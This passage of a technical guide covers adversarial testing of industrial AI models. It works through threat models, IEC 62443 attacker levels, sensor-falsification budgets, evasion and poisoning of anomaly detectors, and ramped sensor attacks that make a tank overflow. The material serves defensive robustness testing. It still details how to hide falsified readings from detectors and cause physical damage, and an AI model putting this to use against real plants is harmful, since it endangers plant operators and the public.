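- Goal: the pump runs for ten minutes while the true pressure is 8.4 bar or higher.
- Knowledge: the four weights, the 8.0 bar limit and every check on the readings.
- Access: the attacker can read all four sensor links and alter any one of them, but can't reach the historian or the relief valve.
- Patience: three months of listening, then one hour of false readings.

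Each line is specific enough to dispute. For example, an electrician who knows that the first two sensors share a cable can object that an intruder would gain access to both.

### The IEC 62443 security levels

Plant engineers already have a scale for attackers in IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation. Each of its four security levels (SLs) describes the attacker that a system should resist. The middle column below condenses the definitions in *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide to the series from the industry alliance ISAGCA. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the levels come with requirements for control systems but don't specify attacks on models.

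| Level | Attacker | Reasonable minimum for a model test |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental | Random sensor errors and common-cause faults |
| SL 2 | Deliberate, with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation | Frozen, replayed or shifted readings on one sensor, and published attack programs |
| SL 3 | Deliberate, with sophisticated means, moderate resources, control-system skills and moderate motivation | Optimised search on several sensors, with knowledge of the process and of its checks |
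| SL 4 | As SL 3, but with extended resources and high motivation | The same search on every group of sensors within reach, after long preparation, plus poisoned training data |

SL 3 and SL 4 assume attackers with the same kind of skill, so an SL 4 test doesn't need a more sophisticated algorithm than an SL 3 test. It should, however, let the attacker manipulate more sensors, take more time and use more routes into the system. From SL 2 upwards, a white-box test remains the sensible default, however little the assumed attacker knows.

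Descriptions of the levels often name typical attackers, but these examples can mislead. The lecture notes OT Security Notes (2026) assign disgruntled employees to SL 2, hacktivists and organised crime to SL 3, and nation-states to SL 4. In 2000, a disgruntled former employee in Queensland released a million litres of raw sewage using a laptop, a radio transmitter and knowledge of the sewage system that went beyond the generic skills of SL 2. In 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard needed only SL 2 methods to break into controllers at American water utilities, because the controllers were exposed to the internet, often with default passwords. Malikussaid and Sutiyo describe both cases. The four attributes are a safer basis for classification than the attacker's affiliation.

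According to the vendor documentation for PLCnext, an automation platform, SL 3 attackers may use tools adapted to the particular plant. Anyone testing a model at that level should therefore assume that the attacker has built a surrogate model from the plant's data.

How easily the attacker gets those data depends on the security level for data confidentiality. The standard gives a zone (a group of assets with common security needs) seven levels, one for each basic requirement, so its confidentiality level can differ from its level for system integrity. In an example from IEC, a zone has level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality. It should withstand a skilled intruder who wants to alter readings, but a much weaker one could copy them. The threat model for such a zone should give the attacker a complete record of past readings, even if it limits how many the attacker can change.

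The standard also separates the level an operator wants (the target) from the level a product can provide (its capability) and the level a finished installation reaches. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part that sets the system requirements, bases the target on the operator's risk assessment for the specific site. A maker who sells one pressure model to fifty water companies can't know each company's target. The maker's practical option is to test against a stated attacker and publish the threat model, so each buyer can compare it with its own target.

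The model should be tested against SL 3 attackers even in a zone that meets SL 3, which is meant to keep them out, because ISAGCA's guide calls for defence in depth, under which a system remains protected after one layer has failed. The threat model also has to specify where the attacker starts. If the attacker starts outside the firewall, the test mostly measures the firewall, so a test of the AI model should normally start with the attacker already in control of one or more sensor links.

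Of the attributes used to define an attacker, skill is the most likely to go out of date. According to Malikussaid and Sutiyo, less sophisticated groups now use leaked tools, and Fuxnet, rudimentary malware that became public in 2024, could disrupt industrial sensors. Ghosh and colleagues have released the FEVA-ICS program, so someone can now run an optimised attack on a detector without being able to write one. Malikussaid and Sutiyo also train a reinforcement-learning agent to search for attacks that disrupt a process as much as possible without setting off the detector. They test it on SWaT and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant.

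The agent works inside a detailed simulation of the plant, so it replaces skill in searching more than knowledge of the site. Intruders are collecting that knowledge too, including Volt Typhoon, a group affiliated with China that has taken network diagrams and operating procedures from American utilities. A tester should therefore date the skill entry and include published attack programs even at SL 2.

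### Few sensors or many

A perturbation budget turns the access entry into numbers. Let d₁ to d₄ be the changes to the four readings in the pump station. An L-infinity budget limits the largest of them:

max |dᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker may alter every reading, but none by more than ε. An L0 budget limits how many readings change:

number of readings with dᵢ ≠ 0 ≤ k

An L0 budget alone does not limit the size of each change, so the tester usually adds a cap c, such as the width of the sensor's valid range. Researchers also use L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, but it does not correspond to any obvious limit on what an intruder in a plant can do.

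The L-infinity budget is popular in image research, where an attacker who can alter any of a digital picture can alter all of it, and a person won't notice if the changes are small. In a plant, an intruder who controls the link from one sensor can subtract 3 bar as easily as 0.2 bar, but each further sensor may require another cable, cabinet or password. An L0 budget reflects that difficulty by limiting the number of sensors altered.

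The choice can reverse a result. Suppose the true pressure is 8.5 bar and all four sensors read it correctly, so that the pump should stop. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 bar lowers every reading to 8.3 bar:

0.4·8.3 + 0.3·8.3 + 0.2·8.3 + 0.1·8.3 = 8.3

The estimate is still above 8.0 and the pump stops. An attacker who may alter only one sensor, but by up to 3 bar, lowers the first reading to 5.5 bar:

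0.4·5.5 + 0.3·8.5 + 0.2·8.5 + 0.1·8.5 = 7.3

The pump keeps running. The same model has passed one adversarial test and failed another, although both testers did their work correctly. A certificate calling this model "robust to adversarial examples" would be worthless unless it included the attacker's budget.

The attacker succeeds by pushing the estimate down by more than 0.5 bar. An attacker who controls all four sensors must lower each reading by just over 0.5 bar. One who controls only the first must lower it by just over 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 bar, and one who controls only the fourth, by just over 5 bar. The operator can therefore also use an L0 test to find which sensor link most needs protection, and in the pump station it is the first.

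L-infinity budgets are still useful in some cases. If all four readings pass through one gateway, an intruder there can change all of them as easily as one, and four small changes are less conspicuous than one large one. Checks on the readings also push the attacker towards small changes. Suppose the controller raises an alarm whenever two sensors differ by more than 1 bar. An attacker who controls only the first sensor can then lower its reading by at most 1 bar without raising the alarm, which leaves the estimate at 8.1, and the pump stops. An attacker who controls the first two sensors can lower both by 1 bar, which reduces the estimate by 0.7 to 7.8, and the pump keeps running without an alarm. The check raises the number of sensors the attacker needs from one to two, and a tester who didn't know about it would have reported one.

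For most plants, the sensible budget combines the two and allows changes to at most k sensors, each by at most c. When k is small, the tester can try every combination. There are 220 ways to choose 3 of 12 sensors and 20,825 ways to choose 3 of 51, but 2.3 million ways to choose 5 of 51. The operator's documents can shorten the list. IEC 62443 requires dividing the plant into zones and conduits (the communication channels between zones), and an intruder is likely to compromise sensors that share a conduit together.

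FEVA-ICS is less useful on this point. Its attack with the label L0 changes 25 or 50 components of the input in the SWaT dataset, which has 51 features, so it reveals little about an intruder with one or two sensors. CorrShift uses an L-infinity budget scaled to each sensor:

εⱼ = 0.01 × (highest value − lowest value of sensor j)

Scaling the budget to each sensor's range is sensible because 0.2 means something different in bar and in degrees. A tester who adopts the formula has to say which records supply the highest and lowest values, since one minute of steady operation gives a much narrower range than a year of data. For a sensor that covers 0 to 10 bar, the budget is 0.1 bar, which is about the error that a class 1.0 pressure gauge may have. In the example at 8.5 bar, a change of that size would lower the estimate to 8.4 bar, and the model would pass easily.

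The budget can also depend on the goal. Ghosh and colleagues allow their gradient-based attacks to make changes of 0.1 on a normalised scale when the aim is to cause a false alarm, but only 0.001 when the aim is to hide an attack. Results for the two goals are not comparable, because one attacker can make changes a hundred times as large as the other's.

### Which constraints to accept

A perturbation budget alone permits combinations of readings that no plant could produce. Citing research on network traffic and phishing, NIST reports that attacks designed for images tend to produce infeasible examples in such settings. Ghosh and colleagues therefore search for the smallest change that flips the detector's classification and satisfies several constraints.

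Every constraint on the attacker makes the test easier to pass, so a tester should accept one only if violating it is physically impossible or would be detected by something in the plant.

**Valid sensor range.** Each falsified value must be within the range the sensor can report. FEVA-ICS cuts off anything outside it. The reading of 5.5 bar in the example is valid on a 0-to-10-bar sensor, but −2 bar would not be. This constraint is usually fair, because control software commonly rejects impossible values. But the tester should use the limits in that software, not the narrower range of values recorded in the historian.

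**Bounded change between time steps.** Write δₜ for the list of changes at time t. The falsification may not jump:

‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖₂ < 2τ

The double bars denote the L2 norm, and τ sets how smooth the falsification has to be. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a thermometer reading that jumps from 10 to 50 units in one step, which would probably trigger a safety mechanism or prompt an operator to intervene. This is true in many plants, but where there is no rate-of-change alarm, the intruder can change the reading by as much as the valid range allows, and the test should permit that.

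**Consistency across overlapping windows.** A detector that looks at four readings at a time and moves forward by one includes each reading in four windows. An attack program that treats the windows as separate inputs may lower the reading from 12:00:03 in one window and raise it in the next. No intruder can do that, because the sensor link carries one value for each moment. The tester should therefore never allow a reading to have different values in different windows. FEVA-ICS meets this constraint by altering only windows that don't overlap or, in CorrShift, by altering the original series before the detector divides it into windows.

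**Untouched actuators.** The attacker may falsify sensor readings but not the commands to pumps and valves or their recorded states. Ghosh and colleagues argue that changing commands often requires deep access to the controller, and that an on/off state is hard to alter slightly. They also want to preserve the physical attack that the false readings are supposed to hide. This restriction is reasonable for an intruder on a sensor cable. It overstates the detector's robustness if the plant uses unprotected Modbus, since anyone on that network can send a command to switch off a pump. An SL 3 or SL 4 test should include at least one run in which the attacker also falsifies the reported state of an actuator.

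If more water flows into a tank, its level should rise, and a detector may notice when it doesn't. Ghosh and colleagues had no model of the plant's physics, so their CorrShift method estimates such relationships from data and tries to preserve them. It computes the Pearson correlation of every pair of sensors, then shifts the readings of positively correlated sensors in the same direction and those of negatively correlated sensors in opposite directions.

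This preserves less than the name suggests. Adding a constant to a series of readings doesn't change its correlation with any other series, so CorrShift would leave the coefficients within a batch intact whether it shifted each sensor's readings up or down. Its pseudocode also uses only the sign of the correlation, so it shifts a sensor with a coefficient of 0.02 by its full budget, just as it does one with 0.98.

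CorrShift does not enforce mass balance. Suppose a tank has a base of 10 m², an inflow sensor with a range of 0 to 5 m³ per minute and a level sensor with a range of 0 to 4 m. With a budget of 1%, CorrShift raises the inflow reading by 0.05 m³ per minute and the level reading by 4 cm. The extra inflow would raise the level gradually, by only 0.5 cm over a minute, but the falsified level jumps by 4 cm at once and stays there. A simple mass-balance check could catch this, so some failures that CorrShift finds may be impossible in a plant that has such a check. An attacker who knows the equation could also build a consistent pair of false readings that CorrShift would never generate. Where the operator knows the balance equations, the tester should include them in the search.

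### Smoothness where batches meet

CorrShift divides the record into batches (60 time steps each in SWaT) and adds one constant per sensor throughout a batch. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the smoothness constraint holds automatically because a constant doesn't change from one step to the next, but this reasoning applies only within a batch. CorrShift chooses the direction of each shift anew for every batch, so it can raise a sensor's reading by ε in one and lower it by ε in the next. The falsification then jumps by 2ε at the boundary, or 0.2 bar for a 10-bar sensor.

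Ghosh and colleagues require ε < τ, and under that condition the constraint still holds for a single sensor. But the formula measures the combined jump across all sensors. If n sensors on the same scale change direction at once, that jump is 2ε·√n, or 10ε for 25 sensors, so the condition would have to be ε·√n < τ. Their published settings omit the value of τ, so readers cannot check from the paper whether its adversarial examples comply. Taken literally, the pseudocode also adds the shift twice to each trial's starting sensor, which would exceed the stated budget, though the released program may not do this.

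The gradient-based attacks are less constrained because they can change direction at every time step. With a budget of 0.1 on the normalised scale, a falsification can change by up to 0.2 between consecutive readings.

A tester can check all of this without trusting the attack program by joining the falsified batches into one continuous series, subtracting the true readings, and finding the largest step for each sensor and for all sensors together. If a step would set off a rate-of-change alarm, the tester can spread it over several readings and run the detector again, because the smoother version may no longer evade detection.

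## Testing anomaly and fault detectors

A detector only reads measurements and raises alarms, so a tester can attack it on recorded data without disturbing the plant. The tester can run the same hour of records through the detector thousands of times, falsifying them differently each time. This convenience is probably why so much published work on attacks against industrial AI concerns detectors. The results can still be hard to interpret, because a detector may pass only because the attack was poor.

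### From a prediction error to an alarm

A reconstruction-based detector models normal operation, usually with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. Engineers train it only on normal records, so it rebuilds normal readings accurately and unusual ones poorly. Related detectors predict the next readings from earlier ones, or each sensor's reading from the others. Each type raises an alarm when the residual, the gap between the reported and expected values, exceeds a threshold.

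Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, describe a typical version. Their detector divides each sensor's residual by the largest one that sensor produced in the training data, then takes the highest result across all sensors:

R = max over sensors of |reported − predicted| / (largest training residual)

The detector raises an alarm only if R stays above a threshold τ for a whole time window w. Engineers choose the smallest combination of τ and w that keeps false alarms below a set number. The window suppresses alarms from brief disturbances, but an attacker who knows about it can prevent the alarm by supplying one plausible set of readings in every window.

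In the invented pump station, suppose a detector predicts each sensor's reading as the average of the other three and raises an alarm when any reading differs from its prediction by more than 0.6 bar. The true pressure is 8.4 bar. An attacker who lowers the first reading by 1.5 bar sets off the alarm. The attacker can lower that reading by only 0.6 bar without setting off the alarm, which leaves the estimate at 8.16 bar, and the pump stops as it should.

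An attacker who controls the first two sensors can lower both readings to 7.5 bar. The detector then predicts 8.1 bar for each of these sensors and 7.8 bar for each of the other two, which still read 8.4. All four residuals equal 0.6, so the detector raises no alarm, while the estimate falls to 7.77 and the pump keeps running. An attacker who controlled all four sensors could lower every reading by the same amount and leave no residual.

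### The order of the attacks

A sensible test starts with clean data and gives the attacker more knowledge at each stage.

Testers need to measure the clean baseline at the alarm threshold that the plant will use. Recall is the share of attack records that trigger an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are justified. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. Accuracy, the share of all records classified correctly, can be misleading. About 12% of the records in the SWaT dataset come from attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 88% accurate. False alarms also have to be few enough for operators to tolerate. The title of *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), an evaluation on a simulator and a real plant, refers to this limit.

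Simple attacks come next, such as random errors, frozen readings and replays of old normal data. Replay often fails when the attacker controls only some of the sensors. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, found that replay increased the number of alarms when the attacker could alter less than 95% of the inputs, because the replayed values no longer fitted the live ones. Partial replay is therefore an easy test for a detector. Replaying every input is more useful for checking the test itself. If recorded normal data in all channels doesn't bring the alarms down to their normal rate, something is wrong with the data or the software.

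The black-box stage follows. Because it needs only the detector's verdicts, it also works on models without a usable gradient, such as decision trees.

In the surrogate stage, the tester prepares the attack on a copy trained on the detector's classifications. The two standard attack methods are projected gradient descent (PGD) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full permitted size. The tester should report how often the copy's output matches the detector's, both overall and for alarms alone. On SWaT, a copy that never raised an alarm would still match a near-perfect detector 88% of the time.

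The white-box stage should include an adaptive attack that also accounts for filters, time windows and plausibility checks. For such attacks, Kravchik and Shabtai built a "wrapper model" that combines data preparation and the detector into one calculation, so that each reading stays the same in every window that contains it.

The adaptive stage should also test threshold updates. Kravchik and Shabtai got better results on SWaT when they normalised the residuals with statistics from the test data, because the plant's behaviour had drifted after training. But if a detector keeps adjusting to recent data, an attacker may be able to raise its tolerance by moving the readings slightly further from normal each day.

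A detector that fails an early stage fails the test, but passing the early stages is much less conclusive. After an early failure, the later stages may still show how little an attacker needs.

### Fourteen detectors in FEVA-ICS

FEVA-ICS, the benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues, covers the black-box and surrogate stages. It tests ten detectors on about 450,000 records from SWaT and four on about 4,200 from BATADAL, a simulated water network. Two of the fourteen are adversarially trained versions of others, meaning their training data included altered records with the correct labels.

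The table shows results for CorrShift, the query-based attack that shifts each sensor by a fixed amount per batch. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, together with the share of attacks in each dataset.

| No. | Detector | Dataset | Attacks caught, clean data | Attacks caught under CorrShift | Normal records flagged under CorrShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random forest | SWaT | 98% | 0% | 100% |
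| 2 | Support vector machine | SWaT | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Naive Bayes | SWaT | 85% | 0% | 43% |
| 4 | One-class support vector machine | SWaT | 69% | 0% | 86% |
| 5 | Decision tree | SWaT | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | Neural network with smoothing filter | SWaT | 85% | 98% | 37% |
| 7 | Decision tree | BATADAL | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 55% | 37% | 100% |
| 9 | Kernel regression | BATADAL | 63% | 0% | 100% |
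| 10 | Autoencoder for sequences | SWaT | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 11 | Deep network for sequences | SWaT | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| 12 | Convolutional network | SWaT | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| 13 | No. 3, adversarially trained | SWaT | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| 14 | No. 7, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 59% | 37% | 75% |

Ten of the fourteen detectors caught almost no attacks, and eight of those ten also flagged nearly every normal record. High accuracy on clean data offered no protection. The convolutional network was the best detector on clean data but misclassified every record under CorrShift.

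These extreme results should be checked because they may come from a mistake in CorrShift's published pseudocode. The algorithm keeps the altered batch that has caused the most errors so far, but it never resets that record when it moves to the next batch. Once one batch has produced an error at every time step, no later batch can beat it, so the algorithm would paste that batch over all the later ones. The detector would then receive the same minute of data repeatedly, which could easily produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%. The released program may not contain this mistake. A tester can find out by subtracting the true readings from the falsified ones. If batches were pasted, the differences would exceed the perturbation budget almost everywhere.

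Ghosh and colleagues conclude that only detectors 2 and 6 kept some robustness. This is hard to accept for detector 2, which caught every attack by flagging every record, and operators would soon switch it off. Detector 6 did better, still catching the attacks but raising false alarms on 37% of normal records.

According to the paper, the smoothing filter in detector 6 may weaken the falsification. This is plausible because the filter spans 101 readings and a CorrShift batch only 60, so shifts in opposite directions in neighbouring batches can partly cancel out. But a smoothing filter passes a constant shift unchanged, so an attacker who knew about it might get around it by holding the same shift for several minutes.

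CorrShift beat the surrogate attacks on most detectors. On the random forest, every variant of FGSM and PGD left recall at about 71%, while CorrShift reduced it to zero. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to CorrShift's queries, which let it respond to the real detector. CorrShift also had ten times the gradient methods' budget for hiding an attack, if both ranges cover the same records. For false alarms it had only a tenth of their budget, which makes its success there more impressive.

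Some surrogates were also poor copies of the detectors. For nine detectors, the simplest surrogate matched at least 98% of the detector's verdicts. For the other five, which include all four on BATADAL, the best of three surrogates matched only 76% to 90%. A failed attack built on such a poor copy is weak evidence that the detector itself is robust.

In the transfer tests, altered records made for one detector often fooled another. CorrShift records made for detector 11 fooled the random forest 90% of the time, compared with 51% for FGSM. On BATADAL, CorrShift's success rate between the decision tree and the nearest-neighbour detector was 74% in one direction and 96% in the other. An operator who runs two different detectors therefore can't assume that one will catch what the other misses.

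Transfer from detector 5 to detector 12 succeeded in only 12.14% of cases with either method. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to detector 5 working on windows of readings and detector 12 on single time steps. But 12.14% is also the share of attack records in SWaT, so detector 12 would produce the same rate if it classified every altered record as normal. The transfer would then have caused no false alarms but hidden every attack, a complete success for an intruder. Testers should therefore report success at causing false alarms separately from success at hiding attacks.

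Two cases are too few to show whether adversarial training works in general. With it, detector 14 caught 37% of attacks, while the original version without it caught none, but about 95% of the retrained detector's alarms under attack were false. Detector 13 did worse than its original, raising false alarms on all normal records instead of 43% of them. Its scores on clean data match detector 3's in every published digit, so the extra training may have changed very little.

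The benchmark took 34 seconds to run for the decision tree on BATADAL and about 60 hours for the support vector machine on SWaT. Measuring the run time early would help anyone who plans to retest after each model update.

### The dispute over physical effect

In 2019, Kravchik and Shabtai reached the opposite conclusion from Erba and colleagues about whether an attacker can hide from a detector and still do damage.

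Kravchik and Shabtai gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector. In one SWaT attack, the intruder falsifies a tank's level sensor so that the level looks high and the tank runs too low. When the detector monitored only that sensor, the optimised readings still showed a high level and escaped detection. When the researchers added one more measurement, the optimisation still found readings that the detector accepted, but these no longer made the tank run low. When they limited the changes to 0.05, the optimisation failed in every experiment. They concluded that the laws of physics make such detectors hard to evade, but acknowledged that they had tried only the attacks in the dataset and had not tested a real plant.

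Erba and colleagues found evasion much easier. Their white-box attacker adjusts a few readings one after another until the reconstruction error is small enough to avoid detection. Their black-box attacker trains an autoencoder on intercepted data, then uses it to make abnormal readings look normal within milliseconds. This attacker never queries the detector, because queries could set off the alarm. On WADI, a water-distribution testbed, altering readings from 4 of 82 sensors reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The black-box attacks also worked against three types of neural detector, and the researchers demonstrated their methods in real time on an industrial testbed.

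The two results are compatible because the attackers falsified different copies of the readings. In the SWaT attack, the false level causes harm because the controller acts on it, so making it look normal removes the harm. Erba and colleagues let the attacker alter the data on their way from the controllers to the supervisory system, which feeds the detector. The physical attack continues regardless of what the detector receives. A tester can tell which case applies by establishing which copy the detector reads.

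Later work has largely settled the second case. The attacks that Zizzo and colleagues hid on SWaT support Erba and colleagues, as do the FEVA-ICS results, even allowing for doubts about the exact zeros. Detector 12 in FEVA-ICS takes its convolutional design from Kravchik and Shabtai, but its results don't refute theirs, because it classifies single time steps, whereas their detector predicts readings from a sequence. FEVA-ICS also leaves out the plant's response, so it can't show whether falsified readings would still do damage if the controllers acted on them.

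### Tennessee Eastman and bearing faults

Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, had already studied attackers who must deceive the controller and the detector with the same readings. They used the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant, and trained models to predict five critical measurements, such as reactor pressure, from other sensors and control signals. The attacker tries to make a critical reading as low as possible, subject to two conditions:

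- |reported − predicted| ≤ τ for every monitored sensor
- at most B altered sensors

This is the same problem as the two-sensor attack on the pump station. It is NP-hard for large plants, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Standard optimisation software can still handle the linear detectors, and the researchers attacked neural networks by approximating them as linear over small steps.

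The neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than the linear models, yet they often allowed larger falsifications. Ghafouri and colleagues also show a sensor attack that raises the reactor's pressure above its 3,000 kPa limit after two hours. They don't report whether this attack stayed below the alarm thresholds.

Their defence changes only the thresholds. It lowers the threshold for the sensor where the attack does the most harm, raises it where the attack does the least, and recomputes the attack after each change. For the linear detectors, this greatly reduced the attack's impact without increasing the total number of false alarms. In the pump station, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.35 bar would defeat the two-sensor attack at 8.4 bar, because the estimate could then fall no lower than 8.03 bar. Since all four sensors there affect the same estimate, the operator would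 probably have to accept more false alarms.

A fault-diagnosis model instead identifies the type of fault. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, attacked six neural networks that recognise bearing damage from vibration. The data cover one healthy condition and nine kinds of damage, which differ in location and size. All six networks were more than 99% accurate on clean signals.

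When any wrong answer counted as success, FGSM succeeded in 66% to 98% of cases and PGD in 92% to nearly 100%. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong answer, PGD succeeded in 97% of cases against AlexNet but in no more than 31% against the other networks. For a plant, the most dangerous error is to call a damaged bearing healthy. Chen and Yan report that this error was hard to cause, while it was easy to make a model confuse one kind of damage with another. An operator would probably inspect the machine whichever kind of damage the model reported, so the high success rates overstate the danger of a missed repair.

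PGD also used more noise. In the paper, the size of a falsification is the base-10 logarithm of the signal's energy divided by that of the added noise, so a lower value means more noise. For the WDCNN network, the value was 1.72 for FGSM and 0.73 for PGD. The PGD noise therefore had about ten times the energy of the FGSM noise (10^(1.72 − 0.73) ≈ 9.8), so the two success rates were measured at different noise budgets.

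Chen and Yan noticed that AlexNet was the only network without data normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the model. Adding it made AlexNet harder to attack, and removing it from the other networks made them easier to attack. This supports normalisation as a defence against FGSM and PGD, the only attacks they tried.

### Contaminated training data

Poisoning needs a separate test because the attack happens before the detector is trained. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on supposedly normal SWaT records that they had contaminated in one of three ways. They added randomly chosen attack records, added the attack records closest to average normal operation, or added random noise to some normal records. They contaminated the data at levels of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training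 data. The 1% level is about 2,800 records, or 46 minutes of one-second readings.

The table gives each detector's clean F1 score and its largest loss across all methods and doses. The final column is the clean score minus that loss.

| Detector | Clean F1 | Largest loss | F1 in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histogram method | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
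| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
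| Angle-based detection | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |

The five detectors that scored best on clean data are the last five in the table. Most of the drop in scores had already occurred with 1% of random attack records, when the nearest-neighbour detector had fallen from 0.848 to about 0.335 and the sequence autoencoder from 0.881 to about 0.440.

A few attack records in the training data are enough to defeat the nearest-neighbour detector because it scores a new record by its distance to the fifth-closest training record. If the training data contain five records from a planned attack, later records from that attack have close neighbours and look normal. An isolation forest builds each tree from only 256 records. If 1% of the training data are attack records, a typical tree contains two or three of them, which probably explains the forest's stability.

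The experiment may overstate the losses from an ordinary data-handling mistake, in which unrelated attack records get into the archive by accident. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so a planted record and a test record can come from neighbouring seconds of the same attack. This resembles a case where an intruder plants records of the same attack they later carry out.

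In other respects the experiment is too easy a test for the detectors. Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds on clean, labelled data, which an intruder in the historian could also alter. They didn't optimise the poison against any detector. Principal component analysis performed best, but they cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which poisoning distorted detectors of that type. Random noise in the normal records had almost no effect, but the noise was small (a standard deviation of 0.15 times that of each sensor), and Ozbek and colleagues don't treat this result as evidence that the detectors would withstand coordinated changes.

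A practical test for an operator would be to retrain the detector with a small number of records from the attacks in its threat model, then measure how many of those attacks it still catches. The number of records should correspond to the time an intruder could spend in the historian unnoticed.

### Signs of a weak attack

A pass means only that the attack failed, and attacks fail for many reasons unrelated to the detector. The published results contain several warning signs.

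PGD repeats the kind of step that FGSM takes once, so with the same budget and direct access to the model it should rarely do worse. Against the random forest in FEVA-ICS, however, FGSM reduced accuracy to 45%, while the PGD variants reduced it only to between 67% and 71%. The attacks were developed on a surrogate model, and PGD's longer search may have fitted that model's peculiarities too closely. PGD may also have stopped too soon. Each step was a tenth of the budget, so it needed at least ten to reach the limit, but the published settings omit the number of steps. Chen and Yan's white-box test used no surrogate, yet every targeted PGD attack on one network failed, while FGSM succeeded in 19% of cases with much less noise, so PGD probably didn't work properly in that test.

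Giving the attacker a larger budget should never help the detector, since the attacker can use less of it. When Ghosh and colleagues raised the budget for hiding attacks from 0.001 to 0.1, the random forest's recall under PGD rose from about 71% to 78%. A search that used the larger budget badly would explain this better than their view that the smaller budget is the more effective design. A tester can check for this problem by plotting the attack's success rate against the budget. The rate should climb steadily and approach 100% once the attacker can set every input freely.

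An attacker with more information should also do at least as well as one with less. In the contamination study, choosing attack records for their similarity to normal operation often did less damage at low doses than choosing them at random. Ozbek and colleagues rightly treat their selection rule as a rough heuristic, since a record close to the average isn't necessarily close to what a particular detector has learned.

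Some defences only stop attacks that rely on the gradient. Kravchik and Shabtai found that adding random noise to the detector's input made evasion even harder, because the noise during the attack differed from the noise during the test. An adaptive attacker would search for a falsification that works on average over many samples of noise. Decision trees and rounded inputs also hinder gradient-based attacks, so a query-based attack is a better test of detectors that use them.

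If any of these signs appears, the tester should repair the attack and rerun it before recording a pass. It also helps to attack an unprotected copy of the detector with the same program and budget. If that copy also passes, the attack is probably faulty, or the budget is too small to distinguish a strong detector from a weak one.

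## Testing controllers in closed loop

Recorded data are enough for testing a detector but not a controller. A controller's output moves a valve, the process responds, and the next reading depends on that response. Recorded data contain only the plant's responses to past commands, so the test has to run in closed loop, with the controller connected to a simulated or real process while the falsification continues for minutes or hours.

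### One millimetre per second

Suppose a water tank has its rim at 2.5 m, and a controller holds the level at 2.0 m by adjusting the inflow. The controller has fast integral action, which means that it adds up the gap between the set point and the reported level over time and keeps changing the inflow until the gap disappears. An intruder makes the level sensor read 1 mm too low in the first second, 2 mm too low in the next, and so on. After t seconds, in metres,

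reported level = true level − 0.001·t

The controller keeps the reported level very close to 2.0 m, so

true level ≈ 2.0 + 0.001·t

The water reaches the rim after about 500 seconds. The operator's screen shows 2.0 m the whole time, and a rate-of-change alarm does not go off because the reading barely changes. An independent float switch at 2.4 m would cut off the inflow after about 400 seconds.

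This controller would pass a test on single inputs. When it receives a reading of 1.999 m, it opens the inlet slightly, which is the right response to that reading. The tank overflows because the controller keeps responding this way for eight minutes. A falsely high reading can instead empty the tank, as in the SWaT example from Kravchik and Shabtai. The pump may then burn out, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025).

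The calculation is the same whether or not the controller is a neural network. Any controller that follows its sensor well will raise the water level in response to the falsified reading. Robustness to ordinary disturbances doesn't prevent this. A leak shows up in the sensor reading and feedback corrects it, but in this attack, feedback acting on a false reading causes the damage. *Control-informed reinforcement learning for chemical processes* (2025) reports better robustness to unobserved disturbances, which is useful in a reactor controller but isn't evidence of robustness to falsified sensors.

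*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some attacks make the task unsolvable even for the best possible controller. The ramp is one such attack if the level is the controller's only measurement, because the readings then look the same as those from a tank with rising demand. A tester should therefore run a conventional controller under the same falsifications. If the tank overflows at about the same time under both controllers, the plant needs another sensor more than a better model. If it overflows much sooner under the learned controller, the model has added a weakness of its own.

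Tests on clean data can't reveal differences in how controllers respond to false sensor readings. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares two versions of a conventional controller on a simulated four-tank process. They perform alike in normal operation, but when a sensor gives false readings, the optimised version suppresses the effect on one of its two control signals and slightly amplifies it on the other.

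### Searching over sequences

Let xₜ be the true state of the plant at time t, vₜ the falsification, κ the controller, f the process and wₜ the ordinary disturbances. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) describes the plant under attack as

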